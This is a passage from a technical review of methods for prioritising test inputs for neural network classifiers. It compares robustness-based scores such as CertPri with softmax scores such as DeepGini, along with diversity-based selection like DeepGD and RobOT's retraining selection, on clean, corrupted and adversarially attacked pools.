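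Besides maximum probability, LSA and DSA, the researchers tested scores based on dropout. Using dropout, they ran each image through 50 versions of the network, each with different random units switched off, and measured how much the predictions varied. The table gives the absolute value of Kendall's correlation between each score and whether the prediction was right. The last column covers both datasets after the researchers added adversarial examples from one of three attacks.

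| Score | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | With adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.43 to 0.67 |
| Dropout, spread of predicted labels | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.50 to 0.71 |
| Dropout, variance of probabilities | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.42 to 0.61 |
| LSA | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 to 0.14 |
| DSA | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.00 to 0.11 |

The correlations for maximum probability and dropout on real images are stronger than "moderate", as Ma and colleagues describe them. A prediction is either right or wrong, so most pairs of images are tied on correctness. With an error rate of 7.7% and no tied scores, the usual version of Kendall's correlation can't exceed about 0.38, even for a perfect ranking. A value of 0.32 would then correspond to an AUROC of about 0.93, and LSA's 0.08 to about 0.60. The first dropout score can exceed 0.38 because many images tie on it when all 50 versions predict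 the same label, so its 0.42 doesn't show that it ranks images better than maximum probability.

The weak results for surprise adequacy don't hold for every task. Asgari and colleagues tested selection on models that classify computer code, with a budget of 200 labels. In one task, where the models had to recognise code whose developers had admitted to taking shortcuts, an adaptive sampling method found a median of 119 failures when guided by DSA and 102 when guided by maximum probability, while random selection found 80. In a second task, finding security vulnerabilities, the same method found 75 failures with DSA and 95 with maximum probability.

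Ma and colleagues concluded from the last column that adversarial examples make an easy benchmark for test selection. The ranking did get easier, but by less than the correlations suggest, because part of the increase in correlation is an effect of the measure. Adding 5,000 misclassified adversarial examples to 10,000 real images raises the error rate to about 38% and the highest possible correlation to about 0.69. On CIFAR-10, the correlation for maximum probability roughly doubled from 0.32 to 0.66, but its AUROC rose only from about 0.93 to 0.98.

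Ma and colleagues think that the artificial noise in adversarial examples makes the network less confident because the training data contained nothing like it. Another likely reason is that attacks seeking the smallest successful change produce images close to the boundary, where the margin is almost zero. On one of Ngnawé and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, 99% of the adversarial examples had margins of 0.01 or less. Almost any score that responds to a small margin will rank such examples at the top. To catch 95% of the fragile unaltered images on the same network, a tester would need a much higher margin threshold of 1.20.

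Another experiment by Ma and colleagues removes this advantage. They attacked 100 images from each dataset and kept the last version of each image before its predicted label changed and the first version after. Both versions are near the boundary, but only the second is misclassified. On Fashion-MNIST, no score had a correlation above 0.07 with misclassification. On CIFAR-10, maximum probability had a correlation of only 0.20, while the dropout scores reached about 0.6. Ma and colleagues write that no score did well on either dataset, which doesn't match their CIFAR-10 figures.

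A later replication study, *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization* (2022), supports the warning about adversarial data. It measures how early misclassified inputs appear in a ranking, on a scale where random order scores about 50%. DeepGini had scored above 98% on adversarial examples in the original experiments. On images with corruptions such as noise and blur, its score was more than 10% lower, and the lowest score in the replication was 68.9%. That is still well above random order, but a tester who had seen only the adversarial results would expect to find errors much sooner than they actually would.

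## Does selecting by robustness find more misclassified inputs?

Labelling fragile inputs first usually finds more errors than labelling at random, but it doesn't reliably find more than ranking by a softmax score such as DeepGini, which takes far less computation. *CertPri* (Zheng, Chen and Jin, 2023) reports a large advantage for a score derived from robustness bounds, but much of it comes from pools that contain attacked images. A later comparison on other networks didn't reproduce that advantage.

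### Measuring a ranking

The simplest measure is the number of misclassified inputs among the first k, where k is the label budget. This is the number a tester cares about, but results for k = 50 and k = 500 are hard to compare.

RAUC, the ratio of the area under the curve, measures the quality of the whole ranking. The researcher labels inputs in ranked order, counts the errors found so far after each label, and adds up these counts. RAUC is this sum divided by the sum for an ideal ranking, which puts every error first.

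Suppose a pool has five inputs, the network misclassifies two of them, and a score ranks those two first and fourth.

| Ranking | Errors found after 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 labels | Sum | RAUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 9 | 1.00 |
| By the score | 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 | 7 | 0.78 |
| Random, on average | 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6, 2 | 6 | 0.67 |
| Worst | 0, 0, 0, 1, 2 | 3 | 0.33 |

With N inputs and M errors, the ideal sum is NM − M(M − 1)/2. RAUC-500 is the same measure restricted to the first 500 positions.

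The RAUC of a random ranking depends on the pool's error rate, e. In a large pool, it is about 1/(2 − e), which is 0.51 if 5% of the predictions are wrong and 0.67 if half are. A RAUC of 0.75 is therefore well above chance on an ordinary test set, but only a little above chance on a pool in which half the images are successful attacks.

Other papers use APFD, the average percentage of faults detected. It is roughly 100% minus the average position of the errors in the ranking, as a percentage of the pool size. A random ranking scores 50% and an ideal one scores 100% minus half the error rate.

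### How CertPri ranks inputs

CertPri ranks inputs by what Zheng and colleagues call movement cost. If the predicted class has a softmax probability of p, they set a higher target for the same class:

t = min{ p × [1 + ln(1 + p)], 1 }.

For p = 0.5 the target t is 0.70, and for p = 0.8 it is 1. The movement cost is the size of the smallest change to the input that raises the probability from p to t, so the label stays the same but the model is more confident in it. The robustness radius is instead the distance to an input with a different label.

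CertPri puts the inputs with the lowest cost first, even though an input near the decision boundary must move far before the network is confident. Zheng and colleagues argue that a correctly classified input already has features that clearly belong to one class, so moving it further has a high cost. A misclassified input, they argue, has features of several classes, and a small change is enough to strengthen those of the predicted class.

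They first looked for this difference in 5,000 ImageNet images, divided into ten groups by top probability. Correct and incorrect predictions had significantly different movement costs, with a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻⁷. This suggests the cost may contain information that the softmax probability lacks. But a p-value doesn't measure the size of the difference, and with 5,000 images even a small difference can be significant.

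The exact cost takes too long to compute, so CertPri uses a bound. Let h = t − p be the gap to close, and let L be the fastest rate at which h can change near the input. A change smaller than h/L can't close the gap. CertPri estimates h/L as follows:

1. Run the network on the input and compute h.
2. Pick 60 random points in a small ball around the input, in six batches of ten, and compute the gradient of h at each.
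3. Keep the largest gradient norm from each batch and fit an extreme-value distribution to these maxima.
4. Use the upper end of the fitted distribution as L.
5. Rank the inputs by h/L, smallest first.

The published pseudocode differs slightly in the fourth step, where it uses the upper end of the rescaled gradient norms without converting it back to the original scale. This conflicts with the paper's theorem and is probably a mistake.

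### The bound is an estimate

Zheng and colleagues describe the movement cost as formally guaranteed. The inequality behind it is valid if L is the true maximum, but CertPri estimates L from 60 points. If the points miss a small region where the output changes steeply, L is too low and h/L is too high to be a lower bound.

CLEVER estimates the robustness radius with the same kind of sampling as CertPri, so the published criticism that CLEVER's lower bounds are often incorrect also applies to CertPri's method.

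The sampling caused problems on speech and graph data, where CertPri did slightly worse than DeepGini. Zheng and colleagues attributed this to vanishing gradients and enlarged the sampling ball from 0.04 to 0.05 times the largest input value. CertPri's RAUC then rose from 0.854 to 0.913 on speech and from 0.842 to 0.882 on the graph data. They made this change after seeing the results, which a tester with an unlabelled pool can't do.

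Another problem would remain even with better sampling. For every input with p above about 0.66, the target is a probability of exactly 1. Softmax never reaches 1 for finite logits, so no finite change to the input can reach the target. Every positive number is then a valid lower bound on the size of the change needed, so even a correctly proven bound would give no reason to rank one of these images ahead of another.

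### What the score responds to

CertPri's score hardly depends on the margin. With two classes and a margin of m, the top probability is p = 1/(1 + exp(−m)), and its gradient is p(1 − p)∇m. Above p = 0.66, the gap is h = 1 − p. If the gradient changes little within the sampling ball, then L ≈ p(1 − p)‖∇m‖, and

h/L ≈ (1 − p) / [p(1 − p)‖∇m‖] = 1 / (p‖∇m‖).

The factor 1 − p cancels, which removes most of the influence of the network's confidence. As p rises from 0.66 to 1, the remaining factor 1/p falls only from 1.5 to 1. The first-order estimate of the robustness radius is m/‖∇m‖, so it grows in proportion to the margin m.

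The same cancellation happens with more than two classes. The gradient of p is then p(1 − p) times an average of the margin gradients against the other classes, weighted by those classes' probabilities.

These three invented images show the effect, with all distances in L2:

| Image | Margin | Gradient norm | Top probability | Estimated radius | CertPri score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1 | 20 | 0.73 | 0.05 | 0.068 |
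| F | 8 | 20 | 0.9997 | 0.40 | 0.050 |
| G | 8 | 10 | 0.9997 | 0.80 | 0.100 |

A tester who ranks by radius or by DeepGini labels E first. CertPri ranks F first, although F is eight times as far from the boundary and the network gives its predicted class a probability close to 1. This happens because F and E have the same gradient norm, and F's higher probability makes its CertPri score slightly lower.

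CertPri is therefore closer to neuron sensitivity, which measures how strongly a network responds to a change, than to the robustness radius. If it finds many errors, that is probably because the network's output changes more steeply around misclassified inputs. That would be useful to a tester, but it wouldn't show that inputs close to a decision boundary are the best ones to label.

### Results on clean and attacked inputs

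Zheng and colleagues tested CertPri on 50 combinations of dataset, network and test conditions, 44 of them classification tasks. The strongest competing method was PRIMA, which alters both the inputs and the network in many ways and records how the predictions change. PRIMA then trains a model to rank the inputs based on these changes, which requires labelled examples.

The table gives average RAUCs over the whole ranking. (The formula printed in the paper adds up correct predictions instead of errors, which must be a misprint, since the paper treats a higher RAUC as better.)

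| Inputs | CertPri | PRIMA | DeepGini |
|---|---|---|---|
| All classification tasks | 0.904 | 0.767 | 0.729 |
| Images, half of them adversarial examples | 0.944 | 0.851 | 0.779 |
| Images, half of them adaptively attacked | 0.883 | 0.567 | 0.536 |
| Clean CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images (calculated) | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Clean text | 0.915 | 0.847 | 0.852 |
| Clean speech | 0.854 | 0.881 | 0.858 |
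| Clean graph data | 0.842 | 0.654 | 0.848 |

Attacked images appear in 24 of the 44 classification tasks, so the overall averages depend heavily on them. The paper doesn't list results for the original images separately, but it reports each method's RAUC on adaptively attacked images as a percentage of its RAUC on the originals: 100.8% for CertPri, 64.6% for PRIMA and 67.3% for DeepGini. Dividing the attacked RAUCs by these percentages gives the approximate RAUCs for original images in the fourth row. The estimate for DeepGini agrees with a separate experiment on original images only, in which DeepGini averaged 0.798.

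On clean images, CertPri is level with PRIMA and leads DeepGini by about 0.08, compared with 0.35 on adaptively attacked images. Its lead on clean text is similar, at 0.06. DeepGini leads by less than 0.01 on speech and graphs, but leads this small mean little because each result comes from one network, with 400 test inputs for speech and 1,000 for graphs.

An adaptive attack changes an image so that the network misclassifies it and a selection method fails to select it. Against DeepGini, for example, Zheng and colleagues first flipped the predicted label and then kept changing the image until the top probability reached as much as 0.99 on CIFAR-10. At 0.99, an image's DeepGini score is only about 0.02, which puts it near the end of the ranking. DeepGini's average RAUC on these pools was 0.536, lower than a random order would score if all the attacks succeeded.

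Zheng and colleagues used three adaptive attacks, aimed at surprise scores, confidence scores and PRIMA, but none aimed at CertPri. They say that an attacker can't target the movement cost because it is formally guaranteed, but CertPri only estimates that cost from gradients. An attacker who knows the network can compute the same gradients and look for a misclassified image where they are small. The experiment shows that CertPri withstands attacks designed for other methods, but a fair comparison would include one designed for CertPri.

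These pools matter when an attacker may have disguised some of the inputs, as might well happen in testing a malware filter. A tester with a pool of ordinary photographs should rely on the clean results.

### A later test of CertPri

*When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* compares a new method, DuFP, with 23 others, including CertPri, PRIMA and DeepGini. DuFP finds the training inputs whose internal activations are most similar to those of the test input. Its ambiguity score is high if another class is represented among them almost as well as the predicted class, or better. Its atypicality score is high if the predicted class has few training inputs nearby. In most of the experiments, the final score gives ambiguity a weight of 0.8 and atypicality 0.2.

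CertPri ran on three of the six datasets: Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The table gives APFD values as percentages. The corrupted images have noise, blur and similar defects, and half of each attacked pool consists of adversarial examples.

| Dataset and pool | CertPri | PRIMA | DeepGini | DuFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, clean | 82.2 | 85.4 | 83.7 | 87.5 |
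| Fashion-MNIST, corrupted | 53.2 | 54.9 | 54.8 | 55.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST, attacked | 48.8 | 59.5 | 51.6 | 66.8 |
| CIFAR-10, clean | 72.7 | 70.0 | 77.2 | 78.8 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 65.6 | 66.4 | 70.1 | 72.5 |
| CIFAR-10, attacked | 49.0 | 56.4 | 49.6 | 55.6 |
| SVHN, clean | 88.9 | 82.5 | 88.7 | 90.9 |
| SVHN, corrupted | 87.9 | 82.1 | 87.8 | 90.0 |
| SVHN, attacked | 52.2 | 58.6 | 50.3 | 65.8 |

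CertPri beats DeepGini on the three SVHN pools by 0.1 to 1.9 points and loses on the other six by 0.7 to 4.5 points. Given the network's accuracy of 80.3%, the APFDs on clean CIFAR-10 correspond to AUROCs of about 0.78 for CertPri and 0.84 for DeepGini.

The results on attacked pools contradict the 2023 results most clearly. CertPri had a RAUC of 0.944 in 2023 on pools that were half adversarial, but here it is within about two points of chance on all three attacked pools. The two papers used different networks and mixes of attacks, and the implementations may also have differed, so the cause of the gap is unclear. But a tester can't count on CertPri's resistance to attack carrying over to a new network.

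Each paper promotes its own new method, and researchers often put more effort into tuning their own method than its rivals. That is a reason for caution about DuFP's lead, and about CertPri's lead in the 2023 paper. It matters less for the comparison between CertPri and DeepGini in *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, because neither is that paper's own method.

More generally, the paper finds that recent selection methods have no consistent advantage over classical softmax scores. This agrees with Weiss and Tonella's 2022 replication, *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*. DuFP did beat DeepGini on all 18 pools in its own paper, but its lead on clean data was only 0.5 to 4.9 points.

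### Comparisons without a robustness radius

Two other comparisons from 2026 are broader in some ways, but neither ranks inputs by robustness radius or includes CertPri. They still show that the simple scores a robustness-based method has to beat are strong.

In *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 methods for selecting test inputs, including DeepGini, entropy, neuron coverage, surprise adequacy and random selection. In 22 classification settings, networks recognised handwritten digits, judged film reviews or detected malicious Android apps. Some pools contained only ordinary test data, while others also contained corrupted, attacked or newer inputs, or had an unusual mix of classes. The researchers used budgets of 50, 100, 150 and 200 labels.

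| Selection method | Average errors found with 125 labels |
|---|---|
| Random | 15.6 |
| DeepGini | 59.1 |
| DSA | 105.1 |

DSA, the surprise score based on distances between activations, found the most misclassified inputs in 21 of the 22 settings. It also found the most in a follow-up on film reviews, with budgets of 500 to 1,000 labels. Zhang and colleagues say it succeeds because it captures closeness to the decision boundary, but the score compares distances to training examples and doesn't measure an input's distance from the boundary.

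Some of the DSA results look too good. One of the film-review networks has an accuracy of 85.5%, yet it misclassified 124 of the 125 reviews that DSA selected. Because there are only two classes, positive and negative, someone could reverse the network's predictions on those reviews and be right 99% of the time without labelling any of them. This is possible, since DSA uses the training data and the network's output doesn't. But a score would also do this well if the true labels had leaked into it, so the result needs an independent check.

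Other studies don't find such an advantage for DSA. On the code classifiers that Asgari and colleagues tested, it did better than maximum probability on one task and worse on the other. In *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), DSA performed about as well as DeepGini, including on film reviews.

That paper's method, NCIP, uses copies of the network saved during training. Late in training, the activations of each class tend to cluster tightly and the classes spread out evenly, a pattern called neural collapse. NCIP uses this pattern to pick 30 varied copies, including the final one. It measures how much an input's softmax probabilities differ between the copies and the final network, then combines this with the gap between the final network's top two probabilities.

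The table averages the published RAUCs over ten networks and five image datasets, all with clean images.

| Score | RAUC, whole ranking | RAUC-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.56 | 0.17 |
| EffiMAP | 0.86 | 0.55 |
| DSA | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| DeepGini | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| NCIP | 0.93 | 0.74 |

Of the methods in this comparison, EffiMAP comes closest to measuring robustness. It changes the input and the network, then ranks inputs by how much the prediction changes. It did worse than DeepGini on all ten networks, so a measure of instability can do worse than a score from a single run of the network. This doesn't settle how well the robustness radius would do, because the radius depends on the worst possible change to the input and doesn't involve changing the network.

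NCIP also measures instability, but under changes to the network during training. An input near the decision boundary is likely to switch sides as the boundary moves. On these image networks, NCIP's average gain over DeepGini is small. On film reviews it can be much larger: for one network, NCIP has a RAUC-500 of 0.70, compared with 0.50 for DeepGini. NCIP requires copies of the network saved during training, so a tester with only the finished network can't use it.

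Even when a method finds many errors, the inputs it selects don't represent the pool, so the accuracy measured on them can be far from the network's true accuracy. In Zhang and colleagues' classification experiments, accuracy on a random sample differed from the true accuracy by an average of 2.0 percentage points. The difference was 35.9 points for inputs chosen by DeepGini and 73.1 for those chosen by DSA. A tester who also needs to know the network's accuracy has to reserve some labels for a random sample.

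### Computing costs and label costs

A computer has to score every input in the pool, but people have to label only the selected ones. The table gives approximate times for scoring 10,000 inputs. The first three rows are for a large, 101-layer ImageNet network, from Zheng and colleagues' measurements. The last row is for the MNIST network with about 100 neurons whose verification times appeared earlier.

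| Method | Time per input | Time for 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepGini | 0.08 seconds | 14 minutes |
| CertPri | 0.36 seconds | 59 minutes |
| PRIMA | 16 seconds | 44 hours |
| Radius from a complete verifier, small network | 99 seconds | 11 days |

The measurements come from different machines, but the gaps are large enough that this doesn't matter much. Most of DeepGini's time here is spent running the network, which a tester has to do anyway to get the predictions. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* reports 0.03 seconds for DeepGini on 10,000 small images, and about 15 minutes for CertPri.

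Suppose computer time costs $1 an hour, and a label costs $0.50 because anyone can recognise the objects. Labelling 200 inputs then costs $100. If DeepGini finds 60 errors, each one costs about $1.67, ignoring the few cents for scoring. Computing exact radii would add about $275, so the tester would have to find 225 errors to match DeepGini's cost per error, which is impossible with 200 labels.

If a specialist doctor labels the images at $50 each, the budget is $10,000 and each error found by DeepGini costs about $167. The $275 for verification would then pay for itself if ranking by radius found two more errors than DeepGini. With labels this expensive, the computing cost hardly matters, and the choice depends on which ranking finds more errors.

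For large networks, though, a complete verifier often can't determine the radius in a reasonable time. The realistic alternative is to estimate it with an attack. Yan and Weng's fastest estimate takes about 12 seconds for 10,000 small images, which is fast enough to be practical, but in their experiments the radius clearly beat softmax only on CIFAR-10.

A tester who doesn't know which ranking works better for a network can use part of the labeling budget to compare them. Suppose the top 200 inputs by radius and the top 200 by DeepGini have 100 inputs in common. Those 100 don't help with the comparison, so the tester can label 30 of the inputs found only in the radius list and 30 of those found only in the DeepGini list, then use the remaining labels on the ranking that found more errors. If the difference is only a few errors, it could easily be chance, and the tester loses little by using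 DeepGini.

### Why confident errors escape both kinds of score

The 7 with a bar through its stem, which a network classifies as a 2, is an example of the errors that are hardest to find. Suppose the network gives the label 2 a probability of 99.9% and a verifier proves that the label stays the same within a distance of 0.05. DeepGini ranks this image near the end because the network is confident, and a ranking by radius also places it late because the image is robust.

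This happens because both scores measure how close the network is to giving another answer, and neither takes the right answer into account. If the network has learned to treat a horizontal bar as strong evidence for a 2, the barred 7 can be far from the decision boundary by both measures.

The radius can catch a confident error if the output changes steeply around the image. With a margin of 7, which corresponds to a probability of 99.9% with two classes, the first-order estimate gives a radius of 0.01 if the gradient norm is 700 and 0.1 if it is 70. A tester who ranks by radius would find the first image early and the second late. This is probably why the radius lost less of its usefulness than softmax did when Yan and Weng looked only at confident predictions. But adding the radius to a softmax score can't help find errors that are both confident and robust.

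Attacked images can be confident errors too. Some attacks stop just beyond the decision boundary, where the image is easy to find from its softmax scores, but PGD and similar attacks can continue until the network is confident in the wrong label. This probably explains much of DeepGini's near-random performance on the attacked pools in *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, since those pools include several such attacks.

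To find confident errors, a tester needs information beyond the network's behaviour around the input, and DuFP uses the training data. Suppose the network classifies a barred 7 as a 2 with a softmax probability of 99.9%. If the training set contains hardly any barred 7s, the image's activations may be unlike those of ordinary 2s, so its atypicality score can still be high. DuFP can miss the error if the network maps the barred 7 to almost the same activations as a typical 2. DuFP's APFD was 15 points higher than DeepGini's on the attacked Fashion-MNIST pool and 4 points higher on the clean pool.

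The tester can also label a random sample of the inputs that every score ranks as safe. This requires no assumption about what the missed errors look like, but it takes many labels. Suppose 5,000 of the 10,000 inputs look safe and the network misclassifies 50 of them, or 1%. A random sample of 40 would contain no errors about two times in three. Even if the tester labelled 300 and found no errors, that would not quite rule out a 1% error rate.

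## Finding different faults and repairing the network

A tester who labels inputs in order of robustness radius can find many errors with the same cause. Selecting for variety as well as uncertainty finds more distinct groups of errors. DeepGD selects inputs this way, but in experiments its average gain over ranking by softmax probability was only two or three percentage points. Retraining on well-chosen inputs can make a network much more robust to attack, which is a different goal from finding the inputs it misclassifies.

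### Why a ranking by radius can repeat itself

A radius describes a single input, so a ranking by radius does not depend on what the tester has already labelled. If the boundary between 4 and 9 is close to many people's 4s, those 4s can fill the top of the list.

Near-duplicates make this worse. If two inputs with the same predicted label are a distance d apart, their radii differ by at most d, because a counterexample for one is at most d further from the other. Two such video frames that differ by no more than 0.002 at any pixel therefore have radii within 0.002 of each other, and usually rank close together.

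Suppose a tester can label 20 images of digits. The 20 most fragile images might include ten errors, all 4s that the network misclassifies as 9s. A more varied set of 20 might include only six errors, but these would involve five different pairs of confused digits.

| Confused pair | Errors in the pool | Found by smallest radius | Found by varied choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 read as 9 | 120 | 10 | 2 |
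| 7 read as 1 | 60 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 read as 5 | 50 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 read as 3 | 40 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 read as 2 | 30 | 0 | 1 |

If one example were enough to repair a whole row, the ten errors would allow 120 repairs and the six errors 300. In practice, retraining a network may take more than one misread 8, though ten misread 4s might be just enough. The varied choice would also lose most of its advantage if the 4s accounted for 250 of the 300 errors.

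A tester can get some variety without labels by grouping the pool by predicted class and runner-up, then taking the most fragile inputs from each group. This grouping can't separate two faults that cause the same confusion, and neither can a count of confused pairs.

### Grouping errors into faults

*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) uses a finer grouping than class pairs. For each of six combinations of network and image dataset, the researchers estimated the number of faults as follows:

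1. Collect the training and test images that the network misclassifies.
2. Describe each image with 512 numbers from VGG-16, a separate network trained on ImageNet, and add its true and predicted labels.
3. Compress these 514 numbers into fewer dimensions with UMAP, a method that tries to keep similar images close together.
4. Find dense groups of images with HDBSCAN, a clustering method that leaves isolated images out as noise.
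5. Count each cluster as one fault.

For a CIFAR-10 network with 12 layers, 2,880 misclassified images formed 187 clusters, or about 15 images per cluster.

This method assumes that errors with similar VGG-16 features have the same cause. The researchers chose the clustering settings partly with standard quality scores, but these scores are higher for compact, well-separated clusters and don't measure whether the images in a cluster share a cause. The method also discards between 3% and 9% of the misclassified test images as noise, so an error that resembles no other doesn't count as a fault, even though it might matter a great deal to someone testing a safety-critical system.

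To check the assumption, the researchers took the ten largest clusters from each of two CIFAR-10 networks. For each cluster, they retrained the network on the original training data plus 85% of the cluster's images, then tested it on the other 15%. If a cluster has a single cause, the retrained network should also classify the held-back images correctly.

| Network | Accuracy on the rest of the same cluster | Accuracy on other clusters |
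|---|---|---|
| 12-layer network | 65% | 28% |
| ResNet20 | 69% | 30% |

(The paper gives 66.64% for the first figure, but the ten results it lists average 64.6%.)

The original networks got all these images wrong, so any accuracy above zero is an improvement. The gains on other clusters may come largely from retraining itself, which can change many borderline predictions. The further gain of 37 to 39 points within the same cluster is good evidence that its images are related, but weaker evidence that each cluster has exactly one cause. The researchers didn't test the many small clusters.

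### Selecting for variety

Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023), in *DeepGD*, build on this earlier work by the same group. DeepGD searches for a whole set of images that does well on two measures. One is the average DeepGini score. The other is geometric diversity, which treats each image's VGG-16 features as a vector and computes the squared volume that the vectors span:

diversity(S) = det(F Fᵀ),

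where each row of F holds the features of one image in the set S. For two vectors of length 1, this equals the squared sine of the angle between them. It is 1 if they are at right angles, 0.03 if they are 10° apart and 0 if they are identical. With 512 features, it is also 0 for every set of more than 512 images, so it can't compare sets that large.

DeepGD starts with 700 random sets of images and improves them over 300 rounds. In each round, it combines pairs of sets, favouring images with high DeepGini scores, and replaces some images that add little uncertainty or variety. At the end, it takes the sets that no other set beats on both uncertainty and variety, and picks the one closest to the best values found for each measure.

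*Adaptive test selection for deep neural networks* (2022) describes another way to choose varied inputs, called ATS, which compares the network's outputs rather than the images. It adds inputs step by step, giving priority to those whose softmax probabilities differ from those of the inputs already selected.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues compared these methods on the same six combinations of network and dataset. They scored each method by the number of clusters it found, as a percentage of the most it could have found. That maximum is the label budget or the total number of clusters, whichever is smaller. The table shows the average scores.

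| Method | 100 labels | 300 labels | 500 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.8 | 20.7 | 30.8 |
| DSA | 30.2 | 42.5 | 56.2 |
| ATS | 42.5 | 54.0 | 66.5 |
| DeepGini | 42.3 | 53.7 | 67.8 |
| Maximum probability | 44.2 | 55.8 | 70.2 |
| DeepGD | 47.3 | 58.2 | 72.0 |

DeepGD finds the most faults at every budget, but at the smallest budget it leads maximum probability by only about three faults per 100 labels. Its lead over DeepGini can be much larger. On one MNIST network, with 100 labels, DeepGD found 42 faults, maximum probability found 41, and DeepGini found 28.

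With 100 labels, maximum probability also finds nearly four times as many faults as random selection, even though it doesn't select for variety. The uncertain inputs here therefore repeat one weakness much less than the fragile 4s in the invented example. The experiment doesn't rank inputs by radius, so it is unclear whether the same holds for inputs with small radii.

The gain from variety seems to depend on the details of the search. On two of the networks, the researchers tried four simpler versions of DeepGD that kept both measures but changed how the search combined or replaced images. With 100 labels, all four found fewer faults than ranking by maximum probability.

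The evaluation is also partly circular, because DeepGD selects inputs that are spread out in the space of VGG-16 features, and the researchers count faults as clusters in nearly the same space. Clustering on other features might give DeepGD a smaller lead. In the 2021 experiments, the correlation between geometric diversity and the number of clusters in random sets of 100 to 400 images was only 0.25 to 0.39 on four of the networks. The researchers also found no significant correlation between diversity and the share of misclassified inputs, so the case for diversity rests on finding different errors rather than more errors.

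In the later DeepGD experiments, ATS does about as well as DeepGini, which doesn't support the claim in the ATS abstract that the method significantly outperforms all the test selection methods in its comparison. DSA found the most errors in the 2026 comparison of 15 methods, but here it finds fewer clusters than every other method in the table except random selection. DeepGD's results come from its developers, so a convincing confirmation would come from another team that clustered the errors without VGG-16.

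### Does variety help retraining?

Aghababaeyan and colleagues also retrained each network with 300 selected test images added to its training data. They measured accuracy on rotated, sheared, zoomed, blurred, brightened and darkened copies of the test images. Accuracy rose by an average of 8.8 percentage points with DeepGD, 7.5 with ATS, 7.3 with maximum probability and 7.1 with DeepGini. DeepGD had the largest gain on all six networks.

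The experiment doesn't include a comparison with 300 randomly selected images, so it can't show how much of the improvement comes from the selection method. Much of it may come from the extra training, since the researchers deliberately left some networks slightly undertrained. On one MNIST network, adding DeepGD's 300 images raised accuracy on the original test set by 11.1 points, as much as adding all 10,000 test images. The other methods' selections raised it by about 10.4 points, and a random selection might have produced a similar gain.

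### How RobOT chooses examples for retraining

In *RobOT*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021) select inputs for a different purpose, to make a network more robust to attack. The inputs are altered copies of labelled images, and each copy keeps its original's label, so the selection saves training time rather than human labelling.

The method starts from the loss, which is −ln of the probability the network gives to the correct label. The loss is 0.01 if that probability is 99% and 4.6 if it is 1%. Adversarial training works best with copies whose loss is close to the highest in the ball around the original image. But losses are high throughout the ball around some images and low throughout the ball around others, so a copy's loss alone doesn't show how close it is to the highest in its ball.

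Wang and colleagues therefore estimate how much further the loss could rise within the ball. Let x be the original image, x′ the altered copy and g the gradient of the loss at x′. For L-infinity distance, their first-order loss measure is

c(x′) = ε × Σ|gᵢ| − (x′ − x)·g.

Suppose an image has only two pixels, ε is 0.1, and the gradient is (3, −1) everywhere in the ball:

| Change to the two pixels | Rise in loss so far | c, the rise still available |
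|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.4 |
| +0.1 and 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| +0.1 and −0.1 | 0.4 | 0 |

A low value means that the copy is already close to the worst input in its ball, at least judging by the gradient. The original image may still have a large radius.

For L2 distance, the paper uses ε × √(Σgᵢ²) and drops the second term. This formula is correct for a ball around the altered copy, but not for the ball around the original image. In the example, all three copies would score 0.32, although one is already at its worst case under the L-infinity limit. The L2 version therefore measures how steep the loss is at the copy, without accounting for how far the copy has already moved.

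RobOT has two ways to select copies once it has scored them:

- The bi-end strategy takes half of the selection from the lowest scores and half from the highest.
- The K-multisection strategy divides the range of scores into equal sections and picks the same number of copies at random from each.

The researchers tested these on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10. They created altered copies of the images with FGSM and PGD attacks, or with one of three tools that try to increase neuron coverage. They selected between 1% and 10% of the copies, retrained the network on them, and measured its accuracy on 20,000 adversarial examples.

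RobOT improved robustness by a reported average of 67.02%, which was 50.65% more than DeepGini's improvement. If the 50.65% is a relative figure, as the wording suggests, DeepGini improved robustness by about 44%. RobOT's advantage ranged from 30% to 85% depending on how the researchers created the copies.

They also retrained networks on examples from the attacks and tested them on copies from the three coverage tools. This test is harder because the networks hadn't trained on that kind of change. The table gives average accuracy over the four datasets.

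| Tool that made the test copies | Both ends | Even spread | DeepGini |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 50.0% | 46.8% | 37.0% |
| DLFuzz | 41.4% | 39.8% | 31.9% |
| ADAPT | 45.3% | 42.5% | 33.4% |

Choosing from both ends did better on average than an even spread, though the even spread did better on SVHN with all three tools. Neither result shows that choosing from both ends beats choosing from one, because the researchers never tried the lowest or the highest scores alone. The low-scoring copies might account for the whole advantage over DeepGini. The researchers also didn't compare against random selection.

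DeepGini's weaker results make sense because it prioritizes copies the network is unsure about, which are often close to the decision boundary. With two classes, a copy exactly on the boundary has a loss of only 0.69, while one that the network misclassifies with 99% confidence has a loss of 4.6. The copies closest to the boundary are probably not the most useful for this kind of retraining.

All these figures measure robustness after retraining, not how many misclassified inputs a tester finds. After retraining on 10% of the attack examples, the networks made slightly more errors on ordinary test images from all four datasets. The largest drop in accuracy was on SVHN, from 88.84% to 87.13%.

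The number of failures was also a poor guide to their value for retraining. Wang and colleagues ran their own test generator and ADAPT for 20 minutes each per dataset. ADAPT produced an average of 17,864 examples and their generator 13,667, but retraining on ADAPT's examples improved robustness by 34%, compared with 51% for the other set.

### Violations from many balls at once

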